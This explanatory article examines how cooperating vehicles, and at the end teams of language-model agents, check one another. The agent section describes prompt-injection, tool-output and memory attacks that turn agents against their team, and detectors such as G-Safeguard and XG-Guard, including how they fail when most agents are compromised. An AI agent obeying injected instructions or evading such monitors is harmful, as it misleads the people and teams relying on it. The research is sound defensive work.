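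The size of the effect varied with the detector and the dataset. With another detector, the rate for MATE was 43 percent, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary vehicle. On V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles, it was 55 percent, compared with 28 percent. The higher rate for ordinary vehicles suggests that MATE already misjudges many honest cars when it works with noisy real data.

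TrustReflect, the researchers' remedy, has each car apply the same defence to its own perception before other cars judge it. If the car's view of a region looks suspicious, it marks that region as uncertain in its message. The other cars then leave the region out when they calculate trust, so the dispute no longer lowers any car's trust score. With MATE, they ignore the disputed objects when updating scores. In the experiments, a car marked a region after two consecutive frames of disagreement and kept it marked for the rest of the ten-frame sequence.

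With TrustReflect, defences wrongly flagged the targeted car 35 to 100 percent less often, depending on the defence and the setting. In the worst case for MATE, the rate fell from 87.76 to 28.57 percent, which is still more than twice the rate for an ordinary vehicle. Detection accuracy improved much less, and in the same case average precision rose only from 83.0 to 83.9. MATE uses trust as a continuous weight, so bringing a car's score back above the threshold may change the merged picture only slightly.

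A dishonest car could also mark its own false data as uncertain. Liu and colleagues point out that the other cars would then ignore those data, so an invented pedestrian marked this way would have no effect. But the car would keep its good score, as the eBay sellers did through their honest sales, and could use it later. It could also withhold what it knows about a real pedestrian by claiming to be uncertain. The researchers did not study this behaviour, and they say that distinguishing honest from dishonest uncertainty is an open problem.

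### Sensitivity and fair attribution

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in most of the defences they tested. A method that reacts strongly to one disputed object can catch a car that sends false data about a single pedestrian, but it can also wrongly flag an honest car that fails to detect one. A method that considers the whole scene is less likely to make that mistake, but it misses false data about a single object.

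ROBOSAC, which compares whole scenes, seldom excluded the honest car in these tests, but it also almost never flagged a car that sent false data about one object. LUCIA showed the same trade-off when the researchers had it average features over larger areas. It wrongly distrusted the honest car less often, but only because averaging also removed the local differences it needs to detect false data.

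SABER reduces false alarms without losing sensitivity, mainly by ignoring errors that are brief or far away. This works for ordinary mistakes, but an honest car that misses a nearby object for a second or more, while the others all see it, produces the same evidence as a car that is hiding the object. Because SABER uses the lowest score as the car's overall trust, one such object could discredit the car. Neither paper tests SABER in this situation or combines it with TrustReflect.

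Cars that wrongly distrust another car also lose sight of whatever only that car can see. When Liu and colleagues excluded one honest car from every frame, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception system. The damage in these experiments was temporary because none of the defences excluded a car permanently. An authority could do so by revoking the car's credentials.

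## Reporting a misbehaving car to an authority

The defences described so far help the ego vehicle decide which cars' data to trust, but a car that sends false data can still mislead the next driver it meets. To stop it everywhere, other cars have to report it to a misbehaviour authority, an organisation that can have the car's permission to take part withdrawn.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) sets out the American design and gives the example of a car that broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one. Where traffic keeps right, the false position can be in the opposite lane, so oncoming drivers receive warnings of a collision that isn't going to happen.

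### What a signature proves

Every message carries a digital signature, which the sending car computes with a secret key. The receiver checks the signature using a certificate from a recognised issuer. If the check succeeds, the message came from a device with a valid certificate and nobody altered it on the way.

The check cannot show that the position in the message is true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will put a valid signature on a wrong position, and so will a car whose owner has tampered with it. Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, call tampered cars internal attackers because they already hold valid certificates.

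Signatures help with accusations because the sender cannot plausibly deny a message that carries its signature, and an accuser cannot forge a signed message from the sender.

### From a failed check to a report

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) specifies the European report. It sorts a car's checks on incoming messages into five classes:

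| Class | The message conflicts with | Example | Evidence besides the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is plausible | A speed too high for the type of vehicle | None |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the sender | A change of position that does not fit the speed | At least one earlier message |
| 3 | Local knowledge, such as a map | A position off the road | Sometimes the map data |
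| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | A position that the lidar contradicts | Sometimes the sensor readings |
| 5 | The sender's other types of message, or other senders' messages | Two cars in the same place | The conflicting message |

A constant three-metre offset passes the first two classes of check because it causes no impossible speeds or sudden jumps. An oncoming car could still detect it with its own lidar, or with a detailed map on which the sender would appear to be driving on the wrong side of the road.

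The oncoming car writes a report containing the original message, the checks it failed and any evidence those checks require. It signs the report and encrypts it so that only the authority can read it. ETSI requires enough evidence for the authority to verify the observations independently, but how much it can verify depends on the class. For classes 1 and 2, the authority can repeat the calculation from the signed messages. For class 4, it has to trust the lidar readings that the reporting car supplies. For class 5, two signed messages can prove that two cars claimed the same spot, but not which claim was false.

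The reporting car uploads its report later, once it has a connection, perhaps over Wi-Fi at home or at a charging station, and does not wait for a verdict. ETSI leaves the choice of which observations to report to each implementation, so the number of reports about a car depends partly on the software in the cars around it.

The specification has dedicated report formats for messages about a car's own movements and for hazard warnings, but not yet for the collective perception message, though the design allows for additions. The three-metre offset fits an existing format, but a nonexistent pedestrian in a list of shared detections does not.

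### Twenty identities for one car

A car broadcasts its position up to ten times a second, so it would be easy to follow if it used a fixed identity. Its certificates are therefore pseudonyms with no real-world identifier, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. In the American design, each car receives at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week.

An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, so a car needed 105,120 certificates a year. Brecht and colleagues calculated that more than 95 percent would go unused, because the average daily commute takes less than an hour. A three-year supply would be more than 300,000 certificates, too many to store cheaply in a car. At 20 certificates a week, a three-year supply is about 3,120.

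The drawback of this saving is that a car can use several identities at once. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as many. A compromised car could sign the same false claim with 20 certificates, and to other cars it would look as if 20 witnesses agreed. This would defeat the Pisa rule, which accepts an unseen vehicle after *m* + 1 reports, since a single car could supply them all. Antonopoulos and colleagues propose treating a car as more suspect when it contradicts several others, which has the same weakness.

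Pseudonyms also make it harder to count offences. A car that changes certificates every five minutes could attract complaints under 12 identities in an hour, and a nearby car's trust score for it would reset with each change. An honest witness that changes certificates during an incident could also count as two witnesses.

### Linking complaints without naming the car

The American design lets the authority find out whether two certificates belong to the same car without learning which car it is. Each certificate contains a linkage value

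v = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ combines two strings of bits by exclusive or. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, supply *a* and *b*, so neither can recognise a car's certificates alone.

Suppose complaints arrive about two certificates. The misbehaviour authority asks the certificate issuer for the encrypted *a* behind each one. It then asks the first linkage authority, which can answer with only a yes or no, whether both belong to the same device. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the issuer and the linkage authority limit these requests and keep records for auditors.

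Reports also carry the reporter's certificate, so the same query could show that several accusers are the same car. It cannot detect a fault that several accusers share, because ten cars with the same lidar fault are still ten different devices.

The documents do not settle how much evidence justifies a verdict. Brecht and colleagues leave the detection algorithms to other projects. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an industry association, says that the systems being deployed have no specified conditions for using each remedy, and warns that inconsistent conditions could lead to unfair outcomes.

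### Withdrawing the certificates

If the authority concludes that a car is misbehaving, it can revoke the car's certificates by adding them to a certificate revocation list, which it distributes to all participants. Cars then reject any message signed with a listed certificate. Listing every certificate of every revoked car would be impractical, because at eight bytes each, three years' worth for 10,000 cars would take about 250 megabytes.

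The authority instead publishes two numbers, called linkage seeds, for each revoked car. Receivers put the seeds through a one-way function to calculate the car's linkage values for the current week and all later ones. Nobody can run the function backwards, so the seeds do not expose the car's earlier journeys. A list of 10,000 cars then takes about 400 kilobytes.

The designers assume that every car can store at least 10,000 list entries. In a system built for 300 million vehicles, that covers one vehicle in 30,000, so a defect in a single popular model could overflow the list. 5GAA therefore considers it important to find out whether a fault affects one device or a whole series. A workshop can repair one device, but if the whole series is faulty, the manufacturer has to find the cause and develop an update.

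Other remedies range from doing nothing to pausing the supply of certificates or revoking only some of them. In its paper, 5GAA suggests choosing a remedy by severity and gives example ratings. Misbehaviour that causes unnecessary emergency braking and requires special sensors to detect is rated "low" if it stays in a small area and lasts a few days at most, and "medium" if it continues for weeks.

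Reinstatement could be automatic after a set time, or it could require a remote test or a visit from a technician. In the 2018 American design, nobody can undo a revocation, and the car has to go through the initial registration again.

The process is also slow. 5GAA mentions a week as a possible time for detection and remedy, and other cars accept the sender's signatures until then. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests shortening this period by requiring cars to contact the credential system regularly, perhaps once a day. Just refusing to issue the car new certificates may achieve little, since a car in the American design can hold enough for one to three years.

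### What operates in 2026

Cars on real roads already use certificates and signatures. According to *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a factsheet from the US Department of Transportation's ITS Joint Program Office, several commercial providers issue certificates for deployments. But 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no commonly accepted certificate policy in North America. If two providers do not recognise each other, their customers' cars cannot trust each other's messages. The European Union has a common policy, now in its third release.

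Misbehaviour reporting is less advanced. SAE International published the American report format, *V2X Misbehavior Reporting*, in 2024, and ETSI updated the European one in January 2026. According to ETSI's text, the EU certificate policy leaves reporting requirements to a future release, but the text cites the 2018 edition of that policy, not the current one.

Engineers have tested the whole process, from detection to revocation, at least once. In January 2020, INTEGRITY Security Services, which sells such a service, announced a test at a US highway research centre. Car and roadside units detected misbehaviour, reported it and received a revocation list that removed the offending device. The test showed that the parts can work together, but did not measure how often the authority would reach the right verdict. There is little public evidence that any authority routinely revokes cars' credentials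 because of reports from other cars.

### A neighbours' vote or a central decision

Researchers proposed a faster method in the 2000s, in which nearby cars exclude an offender themselves. In LEAVE, which Maxim Raya and colleagues proposed in 2007, cars that detect misbehaviour broadcast signed accusations. Once there are enough accusations, neighbouring cars ignore the accused car until the authority can act. In Stinger, which Tyler Moore and colleagues described in 2008, a single car can exclude another without a vote, but it must also limit its own participation, which discourages false accusations.

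The main argument for local eviction is speed. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 kilometres per hour, close a gap of 100 metres in under four seconds, so a decision made a week later comes too late to help the oncoming driver. Local eviction also works without an internet connection.

However, even with an honest majority, a vote is reliable only if each car votes once. Overlapping pseudonyms let a car vote several times, and its neighbours cannot get help from a linkage authority in the few seconds available. Overlapping pseudonyms also weaken Stinger's deterrent if the accuser can continue under another certificate. Formal agreement also takes time. ETSI notes that cryptographic methods for agreeing on a hazard need many rounds of messages and are incompatible with the standard protocol for hazard warnings.

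A central authority can link pseudonyms and compare complaints from different places and dates. It can also detect when all the accused cars, or all the accusers, are the same model. But a central authority concentrates power, and Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone who hacked the system could revoke large numbers of honest cars. They saw no direct danger to life because the applications they considered only warn drivers. That reasoning would not apply to automated cars that brake in response to shared data.

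The two approaches can be combined. A car that detects a conflict can ignore the sender at once, without a vote, and leave lasting exclusion to the authority. 5GAA's paper lists these local "ignore lists" as one remedy. A mistaken local decision affects one receiver for a short time, but revocation needs stronger evidence because it affects every receiver.

### A traffic light as an outside witness

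A sensor that does not belong to any of the cars can provide stronger evidence. Its observations provide external grounding, meaning evidence about a claim's truth that does not come from the participants' agreement. The Italian project FuSeCar uses cameras on traffic lights this way.

When a car within 100 metres of the light broadcasts its position, the software looks for a vehicle in the camera data within two metres of that position. If there is none, it raises an alert, unless the spot is hidden from the camera. It would therefore detect the three-metre offset unless another vehicle was at the false position.

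Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues tested this in a simulation of part of Luxembourg with 536 vehicles, 27 of which sent false data designed to look plausible. In one phase, a car reported emergency braking while continuing to drive normally. The researchers compared the cameras with F²MD, a system in which cars check the plausibility of messages and report their suspicions. They repeated each test 100 times.

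The cameras had a precision of 1.0 in every configuration, so they never flagged a correct message. Their recall rose as more of the 43 traffic lights took part. The best median F1 was 0.94, which corresponds to a recall of about 0.89 at that precision.

F²MD's precision was about 0.4 when 51 cars reported and fell to about 0.23 when all 509 honest cars did, meaning that more than three-quarters of the messages it flagged were actually correct and had been flagged by mistake. The researchers explain that the additional cars supplied partly redundant information and made false positives more likely. All the cars applied the same plausibility check, so adding reporters did not add new kinds of evidence.

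The perfect precision may not hold on a real street. The researchers allow one metre for camera error and one for satellite positioning, but note that tall buildings can cause positioning errors of one to five metres. An honest car with a four-metre error would trigger an alert, and widening the tolerance to prevent this would leave the three-metre offset undetected.

The cameras also cover only the areas around traffic lights, which are at 43 of the simulated district's 300 junctions. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues treat the roadside units as fully trusted and include no protection against a faulty one. A camera knocked out of alignment by three metres could trigger a report against every honest car that passed, and the authority would receive many complaints about different cars, all with the same cause.

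## When several cars make the same mistake

When cars share a fault, they may not flag it as they would a misaligned roadside camera, because their results agree. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has described such faults in blog posts and in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These documents don't cover cooperative perception, but they include enough detail to judge whether a second car could have caught the error.

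### Faults across one fleet

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles with that software.

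The second car would have been a poor check on the first car's prediction, since it evidently made the same one. The first collision was better evidence because it did not depend on the prediction. A message reporting the collision and describing the pickup might have helped the second car, which was still minutes away.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a later fault caused by a single software release. In September 2025, Waymo introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out. The release was installed on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

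Another car on the same release could have made the same mistake. A car on the previous release would have been a better check, because the behaviour appeared only with the new release. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. They compared the fleet's behaviour with its past behaviour, which can expose a shared fault that a comparison between cars at the scene would miss.

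In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cases in Phoenix on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

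Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in late June, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways in November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Three Waymo cars had just entered the same closure on Route 101. Their behaviour suggests that all three would have reported the lane as open if they had cross-checked one another.

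The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed a different kind of dependence. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the resulting delays added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service.

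Another Waymo car could have confirmed that a light was dark, but it would have depended on the same confirmation system, and each request made the queue longer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, which would be a second shared cause of failure for any car that needed remote help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

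### What the cars have in common

These incidents and the tests in earlier sections suggest four groups of causes:

| Shared cause | Example | Witness less likely to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector or driving software | Towed pickup, school buses, closed lanes | A car with another company's software |
| Map or training data | A map with an outdated road edge | A car that does not use that map |
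| Weather or positioning signal | Fog, or a satellite error that shifts nearby cars alike | A different kind of sensor, or a fixed camera |
| Backend | Confirmation requests during the power cut | A check that works without the connection |

A report from a second vehicle can help when a software fault affects detection, but not when it affects the decision that follows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains and gates, which Waymo attributed to how its software detected or responded to them. A vehicle with a different detector could report a chain that the software had missed, but the report would add nothing if the software had detected the chain and responded wrongly.

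NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an example of the second kind. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, although the report describes only one event. A second car could have confirmed the water, but the first had already detected it.

Maps can also spread an error through a fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the affected system, installed on 672 vehicles, by its map version as well as its software release. CAD relies on a stored map to discard lidar points off the road, so if that map puts the edge of the road in the wrong place, every car may discard the points that show the same pedestrian.

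Errors in satellite positioning can go unnoticed in a similar way. Nearby receivers share some of the error that the atmosphere causes, so their measured positions can shift in the same direction. If three cars' measured positions are all two metres too far east, their maps still line up with one another and CAD finds no conflict. A camera at a surveyed position could detect the shift.

Cars from rival companies can make the same mistake if their detectors learned from the same public recordings. If those recordings contain few people in wheelchairs, both detectors may miss a wheelchair user. A buyer comparing the two products would see different code and different neural networks, but no sign of the shared gap in training data.

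### The common-cause calculation

Suppose three cars all have a clear view of the woman in the road, and each misses such a pedestrian 1 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss her with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Reliability engineers have a standard way to correct this figure, the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for backup safety equipment. Let *Q* be the probability that one car misses her, and let β be the share of its misses that have a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause makes every car fail and that the remaining misses are independent. The probability that all three miss her is then approximately

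P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³.

With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00000073. All three cars miss her about one time in a thousand, almost always because of the common cause. This rate is about a thousand times what the independent calculation predicts.

The same calculation for other numbers of cars gives these joint misses per million pedestrians:

| Cars | Independent | 1% of misses have a common cause | 10% have a common cause |
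|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

Even when a tenth of misses have a common cause, a second car removes nearly nine-tenths of the failures. A third car removes only 80 of the remaining 1,081, and the fourth and fifth together remove about one. The probability of failure cannot fall below β*Q*, no matter how many cars take part. Reducing the common share from 10 percent to 1 percent would help far more than adding more cars.

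These values of β are illustrative, and the right value depends on the kind of error. It may be close to 0 for a lidar unit that fails at random, and close to 1 for an object that the fleet's software always misinterprets, like the pickup at that angle. The model ignores causes that affect only some of the cars, such as low sun that dazzles two west-facing cameras but not a third facing east. More detailed models add a separate parameter for each size of affected group.

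### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Giving each car different software seems the obvious way to reduce β. Computer scientists applied the same idea, called N-version programming, to safety-critical systems. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Estimates of its benefit often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without working together. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and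 compared the answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Each failed on an average of about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

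The task required the students to compare angles at limited precision, and several made the same mistake of comparing the cosines instead. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results after rounding. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that unrelated mistakes in different programs could also cause failures on the same inputs.

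Using separate programs still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, so a majority vote would fail about 19 times less often than the average program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

The experiment suggests that any group of separately built systems used to check one another, including a panel of language models, could make the same mistakes, but the factor of ten applies only to these student programs and this task. Cars from two manufacturers might do better or worse. Cars in a single fleet usually run copies of one program, so they lack even the diversity of the student programs.

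Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained why independent development does not guarantee independent failures, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, and let *p* be the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately developed programs both fail with probability

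E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

which exceeds *p*² whenever difficulty varies.

The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. Suppose 95 percent are easy to detect and no car misses them, while the other 5 percent wear dark clothes at night and each car misses them 20 percent of the time. Each car still misses 1 percent of pedestrians overall. But three cars all miss the same one with probability 0.05 × 0.2³, or 400 in a million, compared with one in a million if every pedestrian were equally hard to detect. The cars have no common defect, and their errors are independent for any given pedestrian. Different software alone would not remove this effect, though a sensor that does not depend on visible light might.

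### Looking for joint misses in shared perception

*General Collaborative Intelligence* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a review of shared sensing among cars, drones and robots, lists a common blind spot as one of four conditions under which participants should not pool their data, because pooling would reinforce a correlated error. It recommends withholding cooperation or relying on a single participant's own perception instead.

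That advice is hard to apply to a missed pedestrian, because the ego vehicle would first have to know that the blind spot exists. Falling back on its own sensors would also leave it with the same blind spot, but it would at least stop treating the lack of reports from other cars as confirmation that the road is clear.

The survey proposes testing whether cooperation resolves what objects are and where they are. The test uses OPV2V scenes in which objects pass behind obstacles, and counts how often the system switches an object's identity or assigns it to the wrong class. The survey gives 5 percent as an example of a failing rate. If every car misses a pedestrian, the output contains no identity or class for her, so the test would not count the miss as an error.

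Guo and colleagues come closer with their category for objects that the ego vehicle misses by itself and still misses after fusion. Their formal test is that no box in the fused result overlaps the real box at all.

However, counting such errors would not give the rate of joint misses, because each error could have any of three causes. The other cars may have missed the object too, they may have had no view of it, or fusion may have discarded a correct detection. Only the first is a joint miss. The second calls for another viewpoint and the third for better fusion.

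A direct measurement of the correlation between cars' misses would use only objects that at least two cars could see and would record each car's detections before fusion. In an invented example, two cars both have a clear view of the same 1,000 pedestrians, and each misses 100. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the same people. If they both miss 40, the correlation ρ is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33.

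Researchers could then compare only pedestrians at similar distances and in similar light. If the excess disappeared, differences in difficulty would explain it. If it remained, they could replay the same recordings with a different detector in one car. A lower correlation would then point to the software as the shared cause. This experiment needs no new driving data, since datasets such as OPV2V already contain each car's sensor data and the true positions of objects.

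### Counting the same evidence twice

Several reports can also share an error because they come from one measurement. Suppose car A estimates the woman's position with a variance of 4 square metres (a standard deviation of 2 metres). Car B cannot see her, but it adds A's estimate to its own list of tracked objects and broadcasts the list. Car A then receives a report that matches its own estimate almost exactly.

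If A treats this report as independent, it combines the two variances with the usual formula:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2.

This is the variance that goes with the inverse-variance weights Redmill and Srinivasan use to average matched boxes. It would be correct for two independent measurements, but here the variance has halved although nobody has measured anything new. If A broadcasts the result and B returns it again, the variance falls to 1, and after five rounds it is 0.125. By then the stated standard deviation has shrunk from 2 metres to 35 centimetres, but the actual error has not changed.

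Double counting also affects rules based on the number of reports, such as the Pisa requirement of *m* + 1. If an honest car repeated a dishonest car's claim, the claim would appear to have two witnesses.

Cars can prevent simple loops by broadcasting only what their own sensors have measured. They can also label each measurement with its source and time so that receivers can discard duplicates. Labels are harder to use once a car has merged several measurements into one track, because a receiver cannot easily subtract the part it has already counted. To combine that track with its own correctly, the receiver would need to know how strongly the errors in the two are correlated, and it often doesn't.

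### Fusing cautiously with covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed a method for this situation in *A Non-divergent Estimation Algorithm in the Presence of Unknown Correlations* (1997). Covariance intersection divides a fixed amount of weight between two estimates instead of giving each its full weight. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ of a single quantity, with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, it uses

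1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P[ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂],

where ω is between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. If both variances are 4, then *P* is 4 for any ω. Receiving its own estimate back therefore does not make car A more confident.

The true variance depends on the correlation ρ between the errors. If A averages two estimates that each have a variance of 4, the result has a variance of 2(1 + ρ). That is 2 when the errors are independent, 3 when ρ is 0.5 and 4 when the errors are identical. Covariance intersection gives 4 in every case, so it never understates the uncertainty as long as the two original variances are not too small.

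The drawback of covariance intersection is that it gains nothing from a second measurement of equal quality, even an independent one. It can still combine measurements that are accurate in different directions. Suppose one car's estimate has a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and a car on the side street has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, the usual formula would give 0.9.

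Neither formula can correct a bias that all the sources share. Suppose two cars use the same faulty map reference and both place the woman three metres to the left of her true position, each with a stated variance of 4. Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 4, but the combined estimate is still three metres too far left. The guarantee no longer applies, because the stated variances leave out the bias.

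Cautious fusion does stop false confidence from growing as more cars join. With ten such cars, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 0.63 metres, so the true position is almost five standard deviations away and the software would practically rule it out. Covariance intersection still gives 2 metres, which leaves the true position plausible.

If engineers knew that three-metre errors were common, they could add 3² to each variance, raising it from 4 to 13. The uncertainty of the fused result would then be more realistic, and the car might leave a wider gap. The estimate would stay in the same place until a measurement arrived that did not use the faulty map.

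## Teams of language-model agents that check one another

Cars count the same evidence twice when one repeats another's estimate. In teams of language-model agents, this happens all the time because much of what each agent reads was written by other agents. Mistakes can therefore spread from agent to agent, in addition to any they share because they run the same model. Since 2025, researchers have built detectors that analyze the messages in such teams and look for anomalous agents. These detectors are the closest existing counterpart to cross-checking between cars.

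### Agents as nodes, messages as links

Suppose eight agents answer a multiple-choice question. Five are sound, and three are compromised and argue for a wrong option. Each agent writes an answer with its reasons, reads the answers of the agents it is linked to, and writes a new answer. The team repeats this for three rounds.

Researchers describe a team as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as links. The usual layouts are a chain, a tree, a star with one agent in the middle, and a random network. CPAD also treats its six cars as nodes, but it classifies the group as a whole, whereas detectors for agent teams score each agent or message.

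Most of the tests use three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, false instructions make some agents argue for a wrong answer. In tool attacks, the harmful instruction arrives in the output of a tool, such as an email reader. Memory attacks put false text into the material an agent consults.

### Learning from labelled attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a detector on conversations in which they planted the attackers, so they could label every agent as sound or compromised. After each round, a text encoder turns what each agent has written into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the messages on each link. A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of the agents that write to it, and calculates the probability that the agent is compromised. If the probability is high, the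 software deletes the agent's outgoing links, so other agents no longer receive its messages, though it can still read theirs.

The main score is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it includes honest mistakes. In a star-shaped network of agents running DeepSeek-V3, this share rose from 25 to 74 percent over three rounds of common-sense questions without G-Safeguard, but ended at 29 percent with it. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on larger ones. In a team of 65 agents, the share after three rounds was 12 percent with the detector and 51 percent without it.

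G-Safeguard did not always help. When the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four layouts (in the star layout, 25 percent of the time compared with 17 percent). Wang and colleagues report that the detector recognised attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy in role-playing teams, but they give no separate false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector acts.

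A detector trained on labelled attacks may fail on other kinds of attack. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above guessing, compared with at least 0.94 when it was trained on labelled memory attacks. Their alternative, BlindGuard, trains only on normal conversations and imitates anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' vectors. It scored between 0.73 and 0.79 on the same test.

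### Distance from the group's average

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also avoid labelled attacks. Their detector, XG-Guard, uses the current conversation as its standard. If hᵢ is the vector for agent *i* and there are *N* agents, it calculates the average

p = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

and gives each agent a score that depends on the distance between hᵢ and p. It isolates the agents with the highest scores by cutting both their incoming and outgoing links.

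XG-Guard does this once for whole responses and once for individual words, because a harmful instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise normal message. The word scores also show an engineer which phrases triggered the alarm. In one example, it highlighted "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlights punctuation marks too.

The detector trains on clean conversations, learning to place each agent's vector close to the average of its own conversation and far from the average of another chosen at random. It therefore mainly learns to recognise an agent that has left the topic. This may help explain why XG-Guard is best at detecting tool attacks, with AUCs of about 0.99, and weakest when compromised agents argue for a wrong answer to a common-sense question, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91.

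Pan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but one can be estimated from their figures. Their tests follow an earlier set-up with eight agents, three of them compromised. XG-Guard always flags the three agents with the highest scores, so for every attacker it misses, it isolates a sound agent instead. All 24 of its AUCs are multiples of 1/225, as expected from 60 conversations if the researchers calculated the AUC from the final yes-or-no flags. If so, the lowest AUC, 0.871, means that XG-Guard missed 29 of 180 attackers and isolated 29 of 300 sound agents, a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. The highest, 0.996, would mean that it missed one attacker and isolated one sound agent.

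Those rates apply only when there are three attackers. In a team of eight with no attackers, the same rule would still isolate three agents, a false-alarm rate of 37.5 percent. In practice, an operator would need a threshold that allows for flagging no agents at all.

### When the average moves

This method can single out the wrong agent when most of the agents are faulty. If each agent's vector is reduced to a single number, 0 for sound and 1 for faulty, then four sound agents and one faulty one have an average of 0.2. The sound agents are 0.2 away from the average and the faulty one is 0.8 away, so the faulty agent stands out. With one sound agent and four faulty ones, the average is 0.8, and the sound agent stands out instead.

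| Sound agents | Faulty agents | Average | Distance of sound agents | Distance of faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second row matches the tests. In the third row, flagging the three highest scores would isolate all three sound agents and leave only the faulty ones in contact. Using the median would not help, because the median becomes 1 once most agents are faulty.

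Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents in a conversation are benign. BlindGuard depends on a similar assumption, because it scores each agent by its average similarity to all the others. For vectors of equal length, this is the same as comparing the agent with the group's average. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that uses the models' internal activations instead of their messages, but its tests also include no more than 40 percent compromised agents.

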